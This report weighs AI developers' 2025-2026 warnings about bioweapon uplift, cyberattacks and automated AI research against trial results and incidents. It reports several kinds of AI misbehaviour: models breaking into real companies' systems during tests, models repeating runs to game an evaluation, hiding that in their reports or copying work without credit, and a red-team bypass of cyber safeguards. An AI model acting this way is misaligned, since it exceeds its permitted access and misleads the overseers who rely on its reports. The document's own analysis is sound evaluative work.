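| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the average was well above 1.8 errors, the threshold below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. Participants using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5, who had four days for the task instead of three. Because the groups had about ten people each and conditions changed between trials, such differences are weak evidence about the trend from one model to the next. The participants were trained biologists, so the trial doesn't test the claim about novices.

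Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with novices. Reflection, an AI developer, gave ten people its model, Beam, and ten people a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The trial had no internet-only group, so even higher scores could not have shown whether either model helped more than ordinary tools. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

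### Why trials arrive late

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when participants in the laboratory trial were in their fourth week. The trial's results came out on 18 February 2026, seven months after that decision and almost nine months after Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The reanalysis of the models' advice followed in November, more than fourteen months after the trial's last session.

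One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of this kind could not finish in time to inform the release.

The delay also affects which warning a trial can test. The AI group had access to Claude Opus 4 from the first day, so the result is direct evidence about the model for which Anthropic activated its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's classification. Hong and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the models they added during the trial. The list does not include ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High, and GPT-5 was available only for the last fifteen days. The OpenAI model that participants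 could use throughout was o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High threshold, so the lack of a clear effect is what one would expect from that rating.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check the quick tests that developers run on each model in between. Adding a model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. The plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release when a later trial gives cause for alarm, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model itself. Developers would also need to have the safeguards ready before the result arrives.

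### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A cheaper idea is to estimate a new model's uplift without a new trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

and propose a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test that the model takes alone. Each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials, insert a new model's scores, and run a human trial only if the predicted uplift passed a limit or as an occasional check.

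Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted such a model, and the past trials they list, which contain nine uplift ratios across four kinds of task, could not support one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial and 1.5 in another, both on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and 1.32 in a trial on reconstructing a virus. A regression that uses only the model's benchmark scores would predict the same uplift in all three. Differences between participants, tasks and grading evidently matter about as much as differences between models.

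Some of OpenAI's benchmarks may be saturated, in which case they can't measure further progress. Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to the laboratory result. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, but access to o3 and competing models gave novices no clear advantage on the core sequence. A formula meant to replace trials of physical work would need many more of those trials to be useful.

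The ratio becomes unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody does, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But this result can occur by chance. In a trial the size of the Boston one, if everyone had a 1% chance of success and AI had no effect, about one time in four at least one person with AI would succeed and nobody without it would. At present the method could help decide which models to test first, but it can't show that a warning was right or wrong.

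### Three ways to judge the 2025 warnings

The table below compares the warnings of 2025 with three possible outcomes. It measures harm by OpenAI's standard of "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths. No biological attack on that scale has followed the warnings, though a small or failed attempt might never become public.

| Warning | The company's own classification | Measured novice uplift | Severe real-world harm |
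|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025: the next model may well need stricter safeguards | Correct: Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4 | Unresolved: large gains at a computer, no clear gain in the laboratory | None so far |
| OpenAI, February and April 2025: models are on the cusp of the High threshold | Correct only if a precautionary rating counts | Unresolved: o3 was in both studies, with the same split result, but later models had little testing | None so far |
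| OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models will reach High | Correct only if a precautionary rating counts | Almost untested: GPT-5 joined the laboratory trial for its last fifteen days | None so far |

A reader could call all of these warnings correct based on the companies' classifications, or call them all false alarms by counting only attacks. Measured uplift is the fairest test of OpenAI's warnings, because they were about what models would enable novices to do. Anthropic's warning was a forecast about its own safeguards, so the company's classification is enough to determine whether it was correct.

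Whether measured uplift supports the warnings depends on how much uplift counts as "meaningful". Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. By that standard, the laboratory trial is evidence against the warnings, at least for the models it tested, because the upper limit of its interval is 2.62. If a doubling is enough, the trial was too small to be conclusive.

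Neither company has treated the February result as a reason to remove its safeguards. OpenAI kept its High classification, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes additional restrictions on biology for the version in general use. No laboratory trial has yet tested the models these decisions cover, so the null result from 2025 gives little reason to reverse them.

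## The published record on cyberattack and automated AI research

Warnings about cyberattack are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons. A tester can run a model against a copy of real software and see whether the attack works, and the software's maker can confirm the flaw. Real attacks and break-ins have also provided evidence about these warnings. Warnings that AI will soon automate AI research are much harder to settle, because the predicted event is a change in how fast a company works.

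### Cyber warnings in 2025

Google DeepMind gave an early warning in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025). At the time, its Critical Capability Level for cyberattack described a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below that level but had passed the "alert threshold", a lower bar that the company sets to get advance notice. Google DeepMind thought revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

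In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, lists a score of zero for Gemini 3 Pro on a set of simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish. The few months in Google DeepMind's forecast had passed by November, which makes this the closest thing in the cyber record to a false alarm. But the company had said only that reaching the critical level was possible, so, as with the biology warnings, the forecast's score depends on the probability a reader assigns to "possible".

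On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI cited rising scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

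OpenAI first applied the High classification in cybersecurity 57 days later, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The rating was precautionary, like those in biology, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end. Unlike in biology, OpenAI later made a firmer finding, concluding on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold. That confirmed the December forecast, because a model at Critical has passed High. The lead time was therefore 57 days if a precautionary rating counts and at most 265 days if it doesn't.

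Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025. According to the model summaries on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company instead asked whether a model could help unskilled attackers cause serious damage, or help states and other capable groups do more than they already could. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, failed to reach the critical assets in five simulated networks, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet run mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Two months later, the company found no evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out sophisticated, multi-step attacks on its own.

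Anthropic also reported in its summary for Opus 4.5 that it had disrupted GTG-1002, a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. This does not contradict the test results, because people did the rest of the work, but it shows that a test for full autonomy can miss a real change in what attackers do. No warning in this record had forecast such a campaign.

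### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. After an initial prompt, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks against them. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It intended to release similar models more widely once it had better safeguards, but gave no date.

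Anthropic had not published a forecast of this jump. In February it had written that models were becoming "genuinely useful for serious cybersecurity work", and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* treats the February model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a notable jump too. That was a judgement about a model already on sale. In late March, Fortune reported on a leaked Anthropic draft that described Claude Mythos and its unusually strong cyber capabilities. The public therefore heard of Mythos before the announcement, but the model already existed, so the leak gave no warning before the capability was developed.

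Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and in June Epoch AI tried to settle the argument. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the announcement had treated as one.

For automated AI research, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the line predicts for a model released seven months later, in about November 2026. The 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead of the trend, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

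The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* supports the same conclusion. The institute, which is part of the British government, found that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks from start to finish in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

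Other testers had seen no such gap. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, was just as powerful in third-party tests. Epoch AI explains similar findings about GPT-5.5 by saying that some testers compared it with an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

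The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An organisation that starts searching much harder will find more flaws with any competent tool, and nobody has published a comparison that holds the budget fixed.

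Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, comes closer to a fair test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools. This suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, though one heavily audited project can't show what Mythos Preview would find elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from producing fewer false reports and better identifying which flaws matter.

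Anthropic was therefore right to claim a leap in exploitation, but its claim of a leap in discovery is unproven. No one has directly tested its further claim that broad access could help attackers.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the restriction. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but adds automated filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and redirect them to a weaker model. To test the filters, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could spend up to 400 turns trying to get a model to complete realistic hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on most of the tasks with three earlier Claude models and on 5% with Fable 5. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, found a way past very similar filters to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt the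 method to the launch version.

Anthropic's April warning was about broad access to the ability, and the version it released in June was meant to withhold that ability, so the release was not an admission that the warning was a false alarm. The absence of a catastrophe since then is evidence about the filters as well as the model. The model was also unavailable to the public for part of the summer. Buntz (2026) reported on 26 June in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that a US export-control order was still keeping Fable 5 from the public, and access returned on 1 July.

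Outsiders would find the Mythos case easier to judge if Anthropic had named a threshold. The company wrote in its summary for Fable 5 that the underlying model's abilities in areas including cybersecurity "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". Seven months earlier, it had written that its policy contained no formal cybersecurity thresholds.

### Break-ins during tests, and weaknesses in cryptography

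Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar intrusions by other developers' models. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

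These break-ins support the warnings about capability, since models got into real companies' systems, not only practice ones. They don't show that the models met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires success against many well-protected targets. The Gemini intrusions likewise came more than a year after Google DeepMind's first alert, and they don't establish that Gemini had reached the critical level the alert concerned.

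The cyber warnings were about people using models to attack others, and none forecast that attacks would come through the developers' own tests. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended model behaviour as "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. It raised the rating to "low" in August because the incidents had made the company less certain. No catastrophe had occurred, so the incidents did not show the July rating to be wrong, but they were still a forecasting failure.

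On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

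None of the earlier warnings mentioned this possibility. The closest, OpenAI's September finding about Astra, concerned flaws in particular programs. A software maker can usually fix such a flaw with an update, but a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that relies on it, and replacing the algorithm takes much longer. The companies plan to finish moving to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

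The joint statement is also a warning, and an unusual one, because the companies reported something their models had already done, told the US government before telling the public, and had at least one government agency check it. The warning's lead time will depend on whether attackers find the same weaknesses before the world has switched.

| Warning | Outcome that bears on it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
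| Google DeepMind, mid-2025: revised Gemini models may reach the critical level within months | Gemini 3 Pro still below it in November 2025 | No crossing in the window |
| OpenAI, 10 December 2025: each new model could be High | Precautionary High rating in February 2026; finding of Critical in September | 57 days, or at most 265 |
| Anthropic, 7 April 2026: Mythos Preview is a leap, and broad access could help attackers | Epoch AI confirms the leap in exploitation but not in finding flaws; filtered version released in June | Zero for the ability; 63 days before general release |
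| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | OpenAI finds that it is | 25 days |
| None | Partly automated espionage campaign, reported in November 2025 | Miss |
| None about this route | Break-ins during developers' tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Miss |
| None about cryptography | Weaknesses announced on 5 December 2026 | Miss, but announced before any known attack |

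The companies were fairly good at forecasting the growth of the ability but much worse at forecasting how it would first cause trouble. Misses are also harder to count than they appear from the table, which includes only events that somebody detected and disclosed.

### Warnings about automated AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research because a model that speeds up AI development could cause capabilities to advance faster than the tests and safeguards that depend on knowing what a model can do. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in this area if its effect equals giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level.

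Until early 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". By April it had adopted a new version of its policy. Its current threshold is met if a model could replace all its researchers and engineers or if the pace of progress has doubled. At each release, the company reported that the model was below the threshold then in force, but its reasons for that conclusion changed.

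| Model | Evidence that Anthropic gave | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | None of 7 surveyed researchers thought it could replace a junior colleague | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | None of 18 thought so, but the model reached preset limits on several tests | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None of 16 thought it could do so within three months; most automated tests at their maximum | Below, with the next level's requirements met as a precaution |
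| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI | Below the new threshold |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The same, plus 55.8% on real engineering problems, against the 85% expected of a model able to replace staff | Below the new threshold |

By February, the automated tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied on its staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR argued that sixteen people were too few, and that its own research had found people to be poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal well before it could replace anyone. The current threshold covers that possibility because it includes a condition about pace.

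The warnings became more urgent during 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wrote in June, without giving a deadline or probability, that a system able to design its own successor without human help "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In early November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies list all kinds of risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase might not reflect a high probability.

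The warning was more than legal caution in this case, because an outside group, METR, reached a similar view that week. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the pace had already doubled by July, Anthropic's "may imminently meet" warning came more than three months after the doubling.

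### A test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much more direct experiment, in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

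By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical runs until one came out well by chance. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It also repeated runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its own words, and its report mentioned this only in passing.

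The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so they should only have had to implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra did best. It partly copied the published method without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI concluded that AI was far from automating AI research.

This is good evidence that the models could not replace a whole research staff, though it comes from a single research problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether the pace of progress had doubled, because a company could move faster by leaving most of the coding, debugging and running of experiments to models while people still chose the ideas.

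Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work. Suppose that computing power for training grows at its old rate. Better methods must then arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If finding methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and the latter is unchanged, then

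speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster. The result is very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges, and the square root depends on a simple economic model. It does show that a doubling of the overall pace would require a very large change in how people work, which someone at the company should be able to observe.

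### Why this threshold is harder to resolve

Another team can check a working attack on a browser by repeating it, but to check whether the pace of AI research has doubled, an evaluator must estimate two rates and compare them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treated as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9, that interval gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The same data can therefore support a claim that Anthropic is well short of the threshold or well past it.

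The measured acceleration depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. Cotra reads Anthropic's policy as requiring twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's comparison period runs until October 2025, when Claude was already helping with research. If that help raised the earlier rate, the true acceleration would be larger than 1.9. If the earlier period also contained a faster stretch without AI, the policy's ratio of the recent rate to the fastest earlier rate would be smaller.

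An evaluator must then decide how much of the change is due to AI, and Anthropic has worded this condition in two ways. Under its policy, the pace must have doubled and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. Its model summaries refer to a doubling "attributable to AI". METR's guess is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the pace due to AI alone would be 1.72 times the old one. At that 80% share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one to meet the wording in the summaries, but only 2.0 times to meet the policy's.

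A government institute, a research group and the maintainer of curl could each test Anthropic's claims about cybersecurity, but outsiders cannot check most of its evidence on research speed, which is inside the company. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private one added that it was plausibly above. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

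Standard tests are becoming less useful each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with answers that are easy to verify, unlike much research.

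Anthropic has also changed the definition of its threshold. In November 2025, the threshold was the automation of an entry-level job, a test the company no longer uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. There is now no agreed way to judge whether a November 2025 forecast about the old threshold came true.

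## How far a run of unfulfilled warnings should lower trust

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. It published the full version nine months later, and no disaster followed. Developers then warned about biological weapons in 2025 and cyberattacks in 2026, and they kept releasing stronger models. In July 2026 Joshua Saxe wrote a parable about this pattern, in which a wizard's wands stand for the models and each new wand might be dangerous. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, argues more bluntly that AI companies raise alarms to advertise the power of their products and that none of the alarms has come true.

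The lack of a catastrophe is a fairly weak reason to trust the warnings less, because most of them did not say that a catastrophe was likely. A much stronger reason would be that a developer issues the same warning whether or not its model is dangerous, because such a warning carries no information about the danger.

Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a developer warns about 95% of the dangerous ones. If the developer also warns about 90% of the harmless ones, a warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 5.3%. If the developer warns about 20% of the harmless ones, the estimate should rise to 20%.

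Anthropic ruled out that any model before Claude Opus 4 had reached its biology threshold, and OpenAI placed o3 below its High level, so developers have not warned about every model. Those negative findings give the first positive ones some weight. The complaint that developers warn about everything fits OpenAI's later biology ratings better. The company has classified each new flagship as High since July 2025, so readers now learn very little from another High rating.

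### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it could "imagine" people using models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not mention mass casualties or give a probability or date. This warning was milder than critics suggest when they recall GPT-2, as they often do, as the model OpenAI called too dangerous to release.

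One day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. No warning had yet had time to fail, so this distrust cannot have come from a run of false alarms.

OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it moved from withholding the full model to a "staged release" of increasingly large versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Cornell University researchers had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first selected the better GPT-2 samples.

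OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model in November, although an extremism research centre had shown that people could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. If OpenAI's warning was a forecast that people would soon misuse GPT-2 itself, it was a false alarm. But OpenAI had written about "systems like GPT-2", which could include any later model.

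Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, judged it by that broader reading five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than the team expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money, was not on the list. Clark concluded that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, how widespread they will be and how severe.

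Clark attributed part of the error to the attacker the team had imagined, a malicious group with OpenAI's skill and resources. Few such groups exist, and misuse spread only once the tools became very easy to use. The team had also run no experiments to support most of the items on its list. Clark suspects that withholding the model encouraged others to build copies to prove OpenAI wrong.

This record is better than the complaint implies, but it is bad on timing. The cyber warnings of 2025 and 2026 had roughly the opposite fault. Developers forecast the growth of models' cyber abilities fairly well but missed the ways those abilities first caused trouble. Given both records, a reader should discount developers' predictions of when and how harm will come more heavily than their predictions of what models will be able to do.

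### Small chances and rising ones

In November 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander answered complaints of this kind with a hypothetical in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. A patient wants to take an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

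To see why the doctor was right to keep warning, suppose for illustration that the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg.

| Dose | Chance that it kills, given that the patient survived the earlier doses |
|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% |
| 250 mg | 8% |
| 500 mg | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% |

The patient has a 75% chance of surviving the first three doses, so the doctor should expect three warnings to pass without a death, even though the danger of the next dose keeps rising.

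Alexander also works out how much an unfulfilled warning should count against the person who gave it. The example is whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in response to new American arms for Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between the theories and then sees n new weapons and no strike should give the first theory a probability of

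(1 − p)ⁿ / [(1 − p)ⁿ + 1]

where p is the chance that the theory gives to a strike each time. With p at 2% and n at 3, the result is 48.5%, and the rival theory has risen only to 51.5%. The same formula gives very different results for bolder claims.

| Chance claimed each time | Belief in the claim after 3 non-events | After 10 non-events |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
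| 90% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A pundit who has given three unfulfilled warnings at 90% has almost no credibility left on the subject, but hardly any is lost if the warnings were at 2%. One claim Jones dismisses is an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1% a year, so a year in which it doesn't happen is almost no evidence against the estimate. This calculation doesn't address Jones's other complaint, that the people giving such numbers offer no evidence for them.

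The formula needs a value for p, and none of the six biology warnings from 2023 to 2025 included one. Three non-events would barely lower a developer's credibility if "could" meant 2%, but would remove most of it if "could" meant 50%, and the developer can say afterwards that it meant 2%. The formula also counts each non-event as independent evidence, which is wrong for warnings whose periods overlap.

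Alexander does not think every repeated warning deserves this patience. He imagines a character called Penny Panic, who says before each American election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Alexander argues that nothing makes this more likely from one election to the next, so people should start with some fixed chance and go back to it as Penny's predictions fail. A drug is different because some dose must be toxic, and each larger dose is more likely to be toxic than the last. An old man's chance of dying also rises every year. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug and the old man, because it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500.

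Another of Alexander's examples is a personal mistake. In 2024 Alexander dismissed claims that President Biden had dementia, because Republicans had said the same in 2020 and 2022 and had seemed to be wrong. But a man of Biden's age has roughly a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, regardless of what Republicans claimed. Alexander had wrongly treated the false alarms as a reason to ignore that risk, when they were only a reason to ignore the Republicans.

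### Whether the danger really rises

The comparison with drugs assumes much of what the critics dispute, as several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected. One pointed out that even water is toxic in large enough amounts, so a warning that a drug is "eventually" toxic may be true but useless. The same reader expected the danger from hostile AI to fall over time, because advanced AI would also guard the systems that attackers want to break into. Another reader thought that people with weaker models could contain a stronger one with enough practice.

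How far unfulfilled warnings should lower trust depends on whether they are about capability or harm. Models have become more capable from year to year, so the chance that the next one crosses a given capability threshold tends to rise until some model crosses it. OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra had crossed one such threshold, the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The chance of harm also depends on safeguards, defences and the number of people who want to attack, so it could fall even as models improve. Alexander's analogy therefore supports repeated warnings about capability much better than repeated warnings about catastrophe.

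Other readers asked when someone who believes a danger is inevitable should give up that belief. A reply on Astral Codex Ten answered with a numerical example. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen, and that it is equally likely to happen on any of the next 1,000 days. Your confidence should fall only to 98% after 500 uneventful days, then drop sharply near the end of the period, reaching about 50% after 990 days.

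Another reader proposed an example with boxes. An assistant tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, hides a ball in one of 100 boxes. You then open the boxes one at a time. After k empty boxes,

chance that there is a ball at all = (100 − k) / (200 − k)

chance that it is in the next box = 1 / (200 − k)

| Empty boxes so far | A ball exists | It is in the next box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
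| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% |

Suppose a ball may be hidden in one of several boxes, with each box equally likely to hold it, and the boxes are opened one at a time. Each empty box makes it less likely that there is a ball at all, but more likely that the next box contains one. Arguments about past AI warnings often confuse these two probabilities, treating the chance that a dangerous capability will ever appear as if it were the chance that the next model will have it.

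Unlike both examples, AI has no known end. Nobody knows which model would be the hundredth box, or whether to count in years, computing power or test scores. A forecaster can deal with this only by choosing a measure and a range in advance, and saying what result would count as having opened all the boxes. If the forecaster extends the range whenever a model turns out to be harmless, no number of harmless models can disprove the claim that the danger is rising.

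Some of the readers' objections concern the people who give the warnings. One noted that Vladimir Putin both announces Russia's red lines and decides what happens when someone crosses them, which gives him a reason to bluff. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position. They issue the warnings, usually decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and may gain attention or customers by describing their products as powerful. Another reader gave the example of a commentator who predicts a recession every year and deserves no credit for eventually being right. In both cases it is sensible to ignore the speaker and estimate the danger from other evidence, as Alexander should have done with dementia.

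Estimating a risk without relying on the speaker is easy when a table of death rates exists, but AI has no such table. One reader objected that two people who start from very different estimates will still disagree after they both stop listening to the speaker. Independent warnings are more useful than repeated warnings from one source. A reader suggested that one person predicting the same thing three times means much less than one person predicting it, then two, then ten. In the same week as Anthropic's own warning, METR reported that Anthropic's research had sped up. This was stronger evidence than a second warning from Anthropic would have been because it came from another organization, although METR relied on Anthropic's data.

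### What two uneventful years should change

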